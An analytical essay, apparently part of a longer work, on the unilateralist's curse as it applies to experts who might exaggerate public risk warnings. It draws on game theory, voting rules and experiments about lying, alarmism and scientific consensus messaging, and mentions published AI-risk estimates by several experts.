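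Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people with the same aims cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is a Nash equilibrium, so no one can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. When the strategy involves chance, one person who departs from it doesn't make the outcome worse either. If one of the fifteen experts decides to speak whenever she favours the warning, the chance of a harmful warning rises from 43 to 55 percent and the chance of missing a helpful one falls from 18 to 5 percent, so the average error stays the same. If a second expert does likewise, the average error rises to 33 percent. Each expert may thus reasonably think that her own boldness does no harm, although the group does worse if several of them think so.

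Armstrong also notes that people could probably do better if they had different roles. The table supports this, since one expert who decides for everyone errs less often than fifteen who each restrain themselves.

### Deferring to the group

A group can lift the curse by letting one person decide, and almost any way of choosing that person will do. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person may act, which works because height has nothing to do with optimism. But the rule doesn't protect against the tallest person's own errors, and nobody would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues prefer rules with more obvious authority, and sum up the attitude behind them as "comply in action, defy in thought".

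One such rule is to defer to existing institutions that prevent people from acting alone. After two studies that some feared might help people build biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The procedure had no legal force, but it meant that the boldest editor no longer decided for everyone. A pandemic expert could similarly keep to the estimates that her professional society has approved. This rule is easy to adopt where such a society exists, but the society may be biased, and if there are several, the most alarmed one may still set the message.

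Another rule is to hold a majority vote and abide by the result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms) until they had discussed the dangers, and the halt lasted until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. They decided by consensus, but a vote can serve the same purpose. In the example of the fifteen experts, a vote goes wrong only if at least eight have the wrong impression, which happens 1.7 percent of the time. That figure holds only if their errors are independent, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that all fifteen share.

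Where a vote is impossible, an expert can imagine one and speak only if she thinks most of her colleagues would approve. She can do this without consulting them, but she needs a fair idea of what they think, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that an imagined vote would still help somewhat if the people keenest to act realise they are unusually keen.

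Whether the vote is real or imagined, someone has to decide who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues consider including only those who are able to act, but the result may affect millions of others. Some people are also unable to act only because they decided long ago that acting was a bad idea. For example, a vote on a public warning among experts with good press contacts would leave out colleagues who never sought such contacts because they distrust publicity. It might also be unfair to count the vote of someone who intends to ignore the result.

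A vote on whether to exaggerate would also have to remain secret. If the public learned that a field had voted to say 30 percent when most of its members believed 5, it would discount the figure, so the people the exaggeration is meant to influence can't take part. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem with dangerous knowledge in their 2013 working paper, since outsiders can't vote on whether to release it without first learning it. They suggest imagining how an informed public would vote. To justify an exaggeration this way, an expert would have to imagine the public agreeing to be misled, which it might do in an emergency but probably not as a general practice.

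Better coordination can also serve bad ends. The 2013 paper gives the example of a mafia cartel, which society would want to collapse whenever one boss loses faith in it. A field whose experts have learned to coordinate their public statements could use that ability to downplay a risk that its own research creates. The principle of conformity would not protect the public if most experts agreed to mislead it, because the principle only restrains those who disagree with the majority.

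### Useful mavericks and harmful silencers

History seems to count against conformity. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought he should not, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. The 2013 paper adds that Galileo, on the same principle, should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth moves around the sun, and it admits that this implication is embarrassing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists more such people, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It concludes that in most areas people who act alone do far more good than harm, and that a general preference for conformity would only slow progress.

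Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that a vote might have favoured Ellsberg if it had included the American public. The second reply is too convenient, since one can nearly always find some electorate that would have approved. In the 2013 paper, they also suggest that humanity may have been lucky. If the success of most mavericks depended on whether science as a whole turned out well, their many gambles amounted to one large gamble, and winning it once proves little. Their most persuasive reply is that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence, though this supports the principle only if experts today are less deferential.

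A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse arises among people who share an aim, whereas Galileo and the Church, or Ellsberg and the officials who kept the secret, may have wanted different things. If so, Galileo's and Ellsberg's successes are weak evidence of what colleagues with the same aim should do.

None of these three men is famous for exaggerating, which matters even more for public warnings. Ellsberg released genuine documents, and Galileo and Semmelweis argued for what they believed. Their cases are good evidence against silencing an honest dissenter, but not evidence that people who misstate a risk for the public's benefit usually do good. How often such people do good would be hard to establish, because a successful exaggeration may never be discovered.

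The curse can also affect attempts to prevent harmful warnings. Suppose that five reviewers must all approve an expert's statement before she gives it to the press. The statement would do good, but each reviewer has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 57.8 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of five experts wrongly exaggerates. This is a spoiler case, in which the most nervous reviewer decides. If the reviewers decide by majority vote instead, they wrongly block the statement only about 3 percent of the time. So an expert who wants a colleague to keep quiet, and has the power to make him, should be as cautious about using that power as she asks him to be about speaking.

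Armstrong questions how often individuals need this caution. In his 2016 response, he argues that a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass the molecule on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. By the same reasoning, an expert can be bold in bringing an alarming guess to a scientific panel if the panel will check it before anyone acts. If she takes the guess to a television studio, it gets little checking before it reaches the audience. Armstrong also shows that safeguards can fail. He says that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory answered critics with internal reviews and with reviews by researchers who had similar priorities. Such checks were designed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to think they could handle a small chance of an enormous disaster.

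### When restraint hides evidence

So far the experts have refrained from making a misstatement. They might also moderate their credences and report numbers closer to what the rest of the field believes. This looks modest and has some benefit. In the earlier example of twenty honest experts, the middle credence was 10 percent and the highest was typically 42 percent. If every expert moves halfway towards the middle in log-odds, the highest statement falls to 22 percent. This makes an audience that follows the most alarming expert less wrong and leaves one that follows the median no worse off.

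The benefit disappears when experts hold different evidence. In the earlier example, two experts each found independent evidence that raised their credence from 1 percent to 10, and someone who knew both pieces would arrive at 55. Suppose the rest of the field is still at 1 percent, and each of the two moves halfway towards it in log-odds and reports about 3 percent. A listener who combines the two reports as independent evidence then gets only 10 percent, so two small concessions to the majority have made a real danger look modest.

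Shading can even increase the influence of an extreme voice if experts speak one after another. Suppose one of the twenty scientists who privately believe 5 percent exaggerates and announces 30 percent first. If the other nineteen say what they believe, the average is 6.25 percent. If each instead reports a figure halfway between 5 percent and the average of the statements so far, the final average is about 11 percent. Their deference to one another nearly doubles the average and makes the exaggerator's number look like a shared opinion.

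The public also loses the ability to learn from agreement. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* refers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. When forecasters who rarely agree reach the same conclusion, one can reasonably be more confident in it than any single forecaster is. But their agreement adds little if they reached it by copying one another. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

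Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the danger from AI shows how the problem can arise without dishonesty. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, he said he thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but that 10 to 20 percent was plausible once he took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. If he has come to believe the lower figure, he is not softening his view by stating it. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only his 10 to 20 percent, next to Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent and the 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives to things going very badly. Hinton's figure already includes other people's opinions, but a reader would naturally take the three as separate judgments (though not quite of the same outcome) and would not learn what Hinton himself made of the evidence.

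These problems suggest a narrower norm. An expert would follow the principle of conformity when tempted to misstate a risk, but would report her credence honestly, however far it is from her colleagues', and say how it compares with theirs. She might tell a reporter, "I put it at 30 percent, but most people in my field say about 5." If she has already adjusted her figure for their views, as Hinton did, she would also give the figure she reached on her own. The public would then have her independent evidence and a reason not to mistake it for the field's view.

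This seems better than asking experts to shade their credences. It leaves room for a lone dissenter who turns out to be right, and it restrains only the act that spreads false information. It may also reduce the weight audiences give to the most extreme view. If the added sentence lowered that weight from 0.3 to 0.1 in the field of twenty, the public message would fall from 16 percent to about 12, close to the typical credence of 10, without anyone hiding a belief. Whether real audiences respond this way needs to be tested, and some reporters will leave out the second half of the sentence.

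Honest statements can do harm too. A bank regulator who says that a bank will probably fail may cause the panic that ruins it, so experts in such positions may need to be more careful about when they speak. A warning about a pandemic or AI rarely causes the disaster in this way.

The larger weakness is that the norm restrains only those who accept it, and outsiders can't easily check who does. One expert who announces 100 percent while the others tell the truth can still raise the average, as in the earlier example of five experts. The public may also suspect candid experts of exaggerating. When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published his view of the danger in September 2026, Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Experts who had recorded their credences earlier, for instance in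 a confidential survey, could answer such a charge more easily. They would also learn from a survey what their colleagues believe, which they need to know to say how their own number compares.

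## Experiments: how people act when any one of them can decide for all

Restraint works in theory because people allow for what their colleagues know before they act. Lewis and colleagues tested whether people do this. They cite the team that synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone build a weapon, but it took only one willing team to do the work. In the study, policymakers, doctors and other professionals responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. Like the twenty scientists, the people who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

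### A game with two boxes

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, reconstructs one of the games that is simple enough to calculate. A prize of one cent or one dollar is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B, and everyone wants the group to find it. The group opens Box A unless at least one member chooses Box B, in which case it must open Box B. Each member privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes, with a strength between 51 and 100 that gives the percentage chance that the clue is right. Each member commits in advance to a minimum strength and chooses Box B only if a clue for B reaches it.

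Someone playing alone should follow any clue that points to B, even one of strength 51. In a group, she should assume that everyone else has held back, as an expert does when toning down a warning. If three people all set their minimum at 76 and one of them receives a clue of exactly 76 for B, the fact that the other two held back lowers the chance that B holds the prize to about 53 percent, so choosing B is barely worthwhile. In a group of twenty with the same minimum and clue, the chance is about one in 6,000. The best minimum for everyone to adopt is therefore about 75 in a group of three and 94 in a group of twenty.

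Participants hardly adjusted to the size of their group. In Baldava's approximation of their behaviour, the typical minimum is 76 in a group of three and rises by less than half a point in a group of twenty. A larger prize makes people a little more cautious. The error rates in the table are calculated from this approximation rather than observed in the laboratory. The approximation has individual minimums varying widely around the typical one.

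| Group and prize | Typical minimum | Best minimum | Opens B when the prize is in A | Opens A when the prize is in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, one cent | 76 | 75 | 21% | 19% |
| 3 people, one dollar | 80 | 75 | 16% | 27% |
| 20 people, one cent | 76 | 94 | 78% | almost never |
| 20 people, one dollar | 81 | 94 | 67% | almost never |

Groups of three playing for a cent do nearly as well as they could. Groups of twenty have far more information, yet they choose the wrong box 39 percent of the time, about twice as often as groups of three. If all twenty people adopted the best minimum, they would wrongly open B in 8 percent of cases when the prize is in A, and wrongly open A in 5 percent of cases when it is in B.

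### Small advantages and sole responsibility

Lewis and colleagues explain such results with two opposing tendencies. People often rely on their own information and impose an event that looks only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable.

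In the box game, a clue of 60 gives B a small advantage. The typical player wants a much larger one before choosing B, but in Baldava's approximation about one player in eight would choose it on a clue of 60. A group of twenty therefore has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one such player.

The effect of the larger prize is consistent with the dislike of responsibility. The best minimum depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for a cent and a dollar, but people become more cautious when a mistake costs more. Three people playing for a dollar are too cautious and miss the prize in B more often than they should. In a group of twenty, the same caution helps, but people are still not nearly cautious enough.

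People's willingness to act on a small advantage usually outweighs their dislike of responsibility, but Lewis and colleagues found that this dislike reduces over-imposing when only a few people can impose and they know the stakes are high. That may describe the handful of experts whom reporters regularly call about a grave danger, but it poorly describes a field in which hundreds of researchers can each post an alarming number online.

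Even the handful of experts may feel less responsible than players who open the wrong box, because the harm from an exaggerated warning may be a loss of trust that appears years later and that nobody can trace to one interview. An expert may also feel responsible for staying silent before a disaster, and her dislike of responsibility would then push her towards exaggerating.

### Learning from what others do

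Caviola, one of the psychologists who ran the study, lists it on his website under the subtitle *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*. Economists have found a similar failure in other games. *Cursed beliefs with common-value public goods* (Cox, 2014) describes an experiment in which five people each decide whether to pay for something that only those who pay can use, such as a private park. The project goes ahead only if at least four pay, and otherwise they get their money back. Each person receives a private number between 0 and 100, and the project's value to each of them is the average of the five numbers.

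Suppose paying costs 50 and a player's own number is 40. She might expect the other numbers to average 50, estimate the project's value at 48 and refuse to pay. But her payment matters only if at least three others also pay, which is more likely if their numbers are high. If every player took this into account, each would pay if her number was above about 27. A player who ignored it would pay only if her number was above 50.

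Cox found that people paid much too rarely. He also changed the rules so that the others' willingness to pay suggested the project was worth less, or gave no information about its value. The best strategies in these games differ sharply, yet people behaved much the same in all of them and learned little over many rounds.

The failure makes people too bold in the box game, because one person can open Box B, but too cautious in Cox's game, because the project needs four. If one alarming interview can set the public message, experts who neglect what they could learn from their colleagues' restraint will exaggerate too often. The same neglect can prevent a warning that would have helped if the public listens only when four of five experts sound worried.

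Experiments on jury voting are somewhat more encouraging. Cox, Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) and several later studies found that people in the laboratory sometimes vote strategically, as jurors would if they considered when their own vote is decisive, though game theory does not always predict their votes well. The evidence suggests that many people don't reason this way, and that some others do so only part of the time.

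People seem to learn more from others when they act in turn. Cox mentions studies of giving in which an informed person contributes first and later contributors respond to the information in that contribution. Experts also speak in turn, so they can learn from what colleagues have already said. But when a colleague considers exaggerating and decides against it, nobody else sees that restraint, even though it is what other experts most need to take into account.

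### Lying about a shared return

Unlike the two-box game, the experiment in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, de Geest and colleagues, 2026) let people exaggerate to one another, in groups of 3, 7 and 21. Each of the 189 participants had 25 tokens per round and could keep them all or put them all into a group account. Each contributed token paid every group member either 1.2 tokens or 0.04, with equal probability. Each participant saw a private clue, right 70 percent of the time, about which return applied. In two-thirds of the sessions, participants then told the others "high" or "low", truthfully or not, before everyone decided what to do with their tokens.

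A high clue raises the expected return on a participant's own token to only 0.85, so someone who cares only about money and has no other information should keep it. She still gains from every token others contribute, so she would like them to believe the return is high. If everyone were selfish and expected the others to be selfish too, nobody would believe any message. But in an earlier experiment with groups of three, Cox and Stoddard found that most people told the truth and followed the majority of the information they received, and this trust makes lying profitable.

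If everyone else reports honestly and follows the majority, a participant with a low clue can change what the others do by saying "high" only when the others' clues are evenly split. An even split becomes rarer as the group grows, but a lie that tips the balance then sways more people. Cox and colleagues therefore predicted that the incentive to lie would first rise and then fall as groups get larger.

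| Group size | Chance that a lie tips the balance | People it would sway | Average gain from lying, as a share of the 25 tokens | Participants with a low clue who said "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 2 | 32.6% | 20.6% |
| 7 | 19% | 6 | 43.1% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 3% | 20 | 23.9% | 25.3% |

Most participants never lied. Lying rose slightly with group size and did not fall in the largest groups, where the gain was smallest. The difference between groups of 3 and 21 is statistically clear, but the difference between groups of 3 and 7 is marginal. People lied about equally often in all groups in the early rounds, but later became less truthful in the larger ones.

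Cox and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed more readily how many others they could sway than how unlikely they were to do so. In the box game, people also paid little attention to what group size meant for their own decision.

Some people may have lied because they saw that it could benefit the group, much as an expert might exaggerate to get a monitoring programme funded. When a lie is decisive, there is still a 30 percent chance that the return is high, so each contributed token pays every member 0.39 tokens on average. In a group of 21, the twenty deceived members then get back almost eight tokens for each one they give. They get back 2.3 in a group of seven, and they lose only in a group of three. But the liar also profits, and the experiment does not separate the two motives.

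The slight rise in lying matters much less than the number of potential liars. If every member had a low clue and lied at the observed rate, the chance that at least one would say "high" would be about 50 percent in a group of three and 99.8 percent in a group of 21. As the formula for the curse implies, large groups almost always contain an exaggerator, even if their members are nearly as honest as those in small groups.

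The messages were still useful, and more so in larger groups. When the return was high but a participant's own clue was low, messages raised the rate of contributing from 18 to 51 percent in groups of three, and from 23 to 68 percent in groups of 21. When the return was low but the clue was high, messages in groups of 21 cut the rate of wasteful contributions from 70 to 36 percent. People responded to how many others had said "high", and in a group of 21 one false report rarely changes the majority. An audience that noticed only the most alarming report would lose this protection against false reports.

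### Warning under one's own name

Participants in that experiment could not acquire a reputation for lying, because the others saw how many people had said "high" but not who, and never learned anyone else's clue. By contrast, an expert gives interviews under her own name, and journalists can look up what she said before.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame for being wrong. They expected that if the disaster did not happen, others would think them alarmist and hold them responsible for wasting society's resources. People can have this fear even if, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* suggests, the public punishes a missed disaster more harshly than a false alarm, because a warning about an unlikely disaster will usually turn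 out to be a false alarm. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening, it will fail to happen nineteen times out of twenty. An expert who thinks only of her reputation will stay silent about it unless she expects more than nineteen times as much blame for missing a disaster as for a false alarm.

The fear may grow when people expect to give more warnings later. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably afraid to voice them, because if they seem to be crying wolf, their movement could lose credibility when it warns of the next danger. The essay argues against treating even one failed warning as shameful.

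Simple arithmetic supports that objection. Suppose an expert warns of ten unrelated hazards over her career and correctly gives each a 5 percent chance. There is a 60 percent chance that none of them happens, which would leave an honest expert with ten apparent false alarms. If she had instead given each a 30 percent chance, ten non-events would be much more suspicious, because if those estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that none of the hazards happened.

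With a long enough record, an audience that remembers the numbers can thus detect exaggeration without condemning honest warnings. But none of these experiments follows named experts who warn the same audience for years, so they can't show whether an expert who exaggerates once without being found out grows bolder, or whether colleagues become more careful after a newspaper exposes one of them. A long record also wouldn't help much with a danger such as human extinction, because an expert can warn of it throughout her career without any outcome that would let the public check the warning.

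## Experiments: how audiences combine conflicting and joint warnings

An expert who exaggerates can mislead the public only if listeners take her figure seriously. When people hear two conflicting estimates of a danger, they seem to favour the more alarming one. In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (1997) surveyed people about environmental risks and found that they learned from the information reasonably well in many respects. But when two assessments diverged, they gave "inordinate weight" to the higher one, whether it came from government or industry. He suggests this may explain why the public often overreacts to highly publicised risks.

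### Choosing between two polluted areas

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, asked adults to imagine moving to one of two areas where air pollution could cause cancer. Scientists had measured the risk in one area precisely. In the other, two groups of scientists gave different figures, and each group worked either for the government or for the chemical industry that caused the pollution. A computer program adjusted the known risk until the respondent found both areas equally attractive. The risk level at that point showed how dangerous the respondent thought the disputed area was.

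Respondents leaned towards the higher figure whatever its source. This is partly sensible, because industry scientists have a motive to play down the harm their employer does. It is reasonable to doubt a reassuring figure from them and to give extra weight to an alarming one, which goes against their interest. But distrust of industry doesn't justify favouring the higher of two government figures, and Viscusi and colleagues conclude that people did not rely on the source's credibility alone.

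When the experts disagreed, smokers gave less weight to the higher figure than nonsmokers did and were more likely to average the two. The question concerned air pollution, which nobody chooses, so smokers had no habit to defend. Perhaps people who worry less about their health are more likely to take up smoking, or perhaps smokers have grown used to hearing industry and officials contradict each other. In either case, the same pair of warnings can leave members of one audience with quite different beliefs.

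An earlier study reports enough detail to calculate the weight on the extreme, meaning the extra influence of the highest statement. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and gave them the same kind of choice. For most of them, the danger was a nonfatal nerve disease. In one version, two studies of the disputed area put the risk at 110 and 240 cases per million people. Anyone who weighted the studies equally would have judged the area equivalent to a known risk of 175. The average answer was 191, so the higher study counted for 62 percent and the lower for 38 percent. This corresponds to a weight on the extreme of 0.25.

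The table gives the same calculation for all eight versions of the nerve disease question. A positive weight means that respondents leaned towards the alarming study, and a negative one towards the reassuring study.

| Cases per million, in the order shown | Second study described as newer | Respondents | Average answer | Weight on the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | no | 65 | 178 | 0.13 |
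| 200, then 150 | no | 20 | 178 | 0.12 |
| 150, then 200 | yes | 97 | 182 | 0.28 |
| 200, then 150 | yes | 82 | 174 | −0.03 |
| 110, then 240 | no | 58 | 191 | 0.25 |
| 240, then 110 | no | 29 | 170 | −0.07 |
| 110, then 240 | yes | 94 | 197 | 0.35 |
| 240, then 110 | yes | 74 | 159 | −0.24 |

Much of the apparent alarmism comes from the order in which respondents saw the studies. When the studies were far apart, respondents gave more weight to the second one, and still more if the survey described it as newer. Averaged over both orders, the weight on the extreme is about 0.12 when the studies were close together. When they were far apart, it is 0.09 without dates and 0.05 with them, and neither of these two figures is clearly different from zero on its own.

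This is fairly good news for colleagues who want to correct an exaggerator. When a newer study lowered the risk estimate from 240 to 110, participants gave the newer figure 62 percent of the weight, almost as much as the 67 percent they gave it when it raised the estimate. However, participants saw both figures together, whereas many people who hear a frightening interview will never hear the reply. Colleagues who merely disagree at a press conference are also less persuasive than a new study.

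### A fifth of the audience

Respondents differed more than the average answer suggests. Of the 58 who saw 110 followed by 240, 13 answered exactly 240, giving the lower study no weight. The other 45 gave an average answer of 177, almost the midpoint. The weight of 0.25 on the extreme therefore came mostly from the fifth or so of respondents who followed the alarming study completely, rather than from everybody leaning a little towards it.

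Suppose an audience responded this way to the twenty honest experts described earlier, whose typical credence is 10 percent and whose highest is 42 percent. If 22 percent of listeners adopted the highest figure and the rest believed 10 percent, the average belief would be about 17 percent, but the typical listener would not be misled. The alarmed listeners could still have a large influence if they wrote to politicians more often than everyone else did. Viscusi and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the median respondent weighted the studies about equally, but they warn that people with extreme reactions may strongly influence how society responds.

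Even when people weight two estimates equally, the more alarming one can have most of the influence if the estimates are far enough apart. In their 1999 paper, Viscusi and colleagues cite a British scientist who predicted that the human form of mad cow disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 British consumers. A reader who takes the midpoint expects about 250,000 deaths, which is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower. If she averaged the logarithms, as the earlier calculations averaged log-odds, she would expect about 16,000. When estimates are far apart, the scale on which people average them may therefore matter more than any special attention to the worst case.

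The answers may also overstate what respondents believed. Someone who thinks the disputed risk is 175 might still accept a known risk of 190 because she dislikes uncertainty, and the survey does not separate this dislike from belief. But a dislike of wide ranges cannot explain all the results. Other respondents learned that several studies of lymph cancer averaged 130 cases per million, with a range of either 105 to 135 or 125 to 155, both 30 wide. With the lower range, the possibility of a much better outcome did not reduce the average answer, which was 130.4. With the higher range, the possibility of a much worse outcome made the average answer significantly greater.

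### Listeners who already have an opinion

Viscusi's respondents knew nothing about the areas beyond what the survey told them, but most people who hear a public warning already have some idea of the danger. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, measured such ideas before presenting any conflicting forecasts. She showed 608 economics students the recent temperatures in their region, which averaged 63.5 degrees Fahrenheit, and asked for their best, highest and lowest guesses for the decade from 2011 to 2020. The students then broke a seal in the questionnaire, saw two invented forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and guessed again. She varied the forecasts across sixteen versions.

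The students' new guesses were roughly weighted averages of their old ones and the two forecasts. The further apart the forecasts were, the more weight students gave to their earlier beliefs. An expert can therefore reduce a warning's influence by disputing it, even without convincing anyone that the danger is small, because disagreement makes people rely more on their earlier opinion. Cameron notes that this could help people who want to confuse the public choose their targets. In her sample, the effect was stronger for women's best guesses than for men's, and weaker for those of students who considered themselves well informed about the environment.

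Cameron also reports that her students were not, on average, "alarmist learners", which here means people who give outside information a total weight above one and so move further than the forecasts justify. This does not contradict Viscusi, because a student could give the higher forecast three times the weight of the lower and still not count as alarmist. Cameron's result shows that students did not overreact to the forecasts as a whole, but not whether they favoured the hotter one. They were also predicting a temperature, which frightens people less than a chance of cancer.

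Other experiments suggest that listeners discount opinions far from their own. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 historical events from the past 300 years. The students then saw other people's estimates (two per question for 55 students, four for 61 and eight for 54) and could revise their own, with a bonus of 25 cents for each answer more accurate than average. Advice improved their accuracy, but by less than it could have, because they relied on estimates close to their own and largely ignored distant ones. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this *egocentric trimming*.

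Egocentric trimming can keep an audience divided over warnings. Take the earlier five experts, who say 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and two listeners who start from beliefs of 10 and 40 percent. If each listener averages her own figure with all five experts', they end at 22.5 and 27.5 percent. If each first drops the two experts furthest from her own view, they end at about 14 and 35 percent. The first listener drops the expert who says 50 percent, but the second is influenced a good deal by him, so the most alarming expert mainly influences people who were already worried.

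Discounting also doesn't always remove the reward for exaggerating. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe an older experiment, by Bochner and Insko, that recommended various amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. As the advice became more extreme, people moved a smaller share of the way towards it, thought of more counterarguments and disparaged its source. But a listener who moves a smaller share of the way can still move further overall if the advice is far enough from her own view. Suppose she believes 5 percent and would move 30 percent of the way towards an expert who says 15, to 8 percent. If she would move only 15 percent of the way towards an expert who says 45, she would end up at 11. The exaggeration would backfire only if she dismissed it almost entirely, for example by moving just 5 percent of the way, to 7.

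### Two voices or many

A listener with two estimates and no opinion of her own cannot tell which is the outlier, because each is equally far from the midpoint. A third estimate can settle this. If studies find 110, 115 and 240 cases per million, 240 looks like a mistake, or at least seems to need explaining. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) found that people who saw a small set of opinions discounted an extreme one.

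The experiments don't establish that a lone exaggerator has great influence in a debate between two experts but little in a crowd, because they differ in more than the number of voices. Viscusi's respondents judged dangers about which they had no opinion, while Yaniv and Milyavsky's students judged dates they had already guessed. Guessing a date ten years too early is no worse than guessing it ten years too late, but someone who underestimates a cancer risk may die of it. People might therefore follow the most alarming of eight cancer studies out of caution, even if they would ignore an outlier among eight dates. A better test would keep Viscusi's choice between areas and add more studies, for example 110, 115, 120, 125 and 240. An answer near 142, the plain average, would mean that with more voices people gave the highest figure no extra weight. An answer near 190 would mean that they still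 gave it more than half of the weight.

Discounting an outlier helps only if the outlier is wrong. Yaniv and Milyavsky find that dropping opinions far from the consensus improves accuracy, while dropping those far from one's own helps much less. But the consensus can also be wrong, for example when one expert has evidence that the others lack. Harries and colleagues also gave people feedback on whether the outlying opinions were accurate. This feedback easily strengthened the habit of discounting outliers, but undoing the habit was harder. An audience may therefore keep ignoring a lone expert even after she has been proved right several times.

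### When experts speak together

A joint statement can spare listeners the work of combining conflicting figures. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, with 10,527 people recruited online. One group of 3,488 read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another 3,527 read the same message plus a statement that 88 percent of scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The remaining 3,512 read an unrelated text.

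Before reading anything, 72 percent of participants underestimated the agreement on human-caused climate change, and the average estimate was 12 percentage points too low. The table shows how far each message moved people compared with the unrelated text. The numbers are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | 97 percent message | 97 percent and "crisis" message |
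|---|---|---|
| How many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Own belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Own belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Own belief that climate change is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row comes closest to measuring the public message. A *d* of 0.47 places the average reader of the message above about 68 percent of those who did not read it. The figure is 52 percent for worry and 51 percent for support for public action, which is almost no change. People readily accept that scientists agree, but a single message changes their own beliefs only a little and has no measurable effect on their policy views.

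Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool earlier experiments and found similar results. The effect of consensus messages was 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on people's own climate attitudes. One of the meta-analyses found that climate messages in general had no effect on support for public action, though some experiments, mostly in the United States, did find one. Repetition might help, since the change in perceived agreement lasts for days or weeks, but the message had less effect on people who already knew it. The 27-country samples were also far from typical, as 68 percent of the participants had a university degree.

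The more alarming message raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (*d* = 0.23 compared with the unrelated text), but it did not increase worry or support for action beyond the plainer message. One reason may be that participants already had a fairly accurate idea of this agreement, underestimating it by only 4 percentage points. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent agreement may not be convincing enough, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken a message. If so, experts who draft a joint statement face a trade-off, since stronger wording will probably attract fewer signatures, and readers may notice that some experts did not sign.

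### What a little dissent does

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment that varied scientists' apparent certainty about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy, and the effect did not depend on respondents' socioeconomic background.

This result concerns policy support, which consensus messages barely changed in the 27-country test. Perhaps people treat agreement among scientists as normal and disagreement as a reason to wait. Voters who mildly favour a costly policy may not need further endorsement from scientists, but may drop the policy if some scientists object. If so, a joint warning is close to a spoiler case, since one reassuring expert can cancel its effect. But the two experiments used different messages, issues and populations, so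 the contrast may have other causes.

*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* allows a fairer comparison because it tested high and low agreement in the same experiment. It compared people who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree with people who read that only 63 percent do, and it included a similar pair of messages about genetically modified food. As the title indicates, beliefs shifted when people's idea of the consensus changed. The experiment again measured beliefs, not policy views. Its low-agreement message also described a deeply divided field, whereas a single dissenter among twenty experts leaves agreement at 95 percent.

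Audiences can tell how small such a dissent is only if they know the numbers. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that numerical statements about climate scientists' agreement led a national sample of American adults to give higher estimates of it than statements without numbers did. "Nineteen of the twenty specialists we asked share this concern" will therefore probably withstand one colleague's reassurances better than "experts are concerned", which the colleague's next interview will seem to refute.

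### Experiments on warnings about AI

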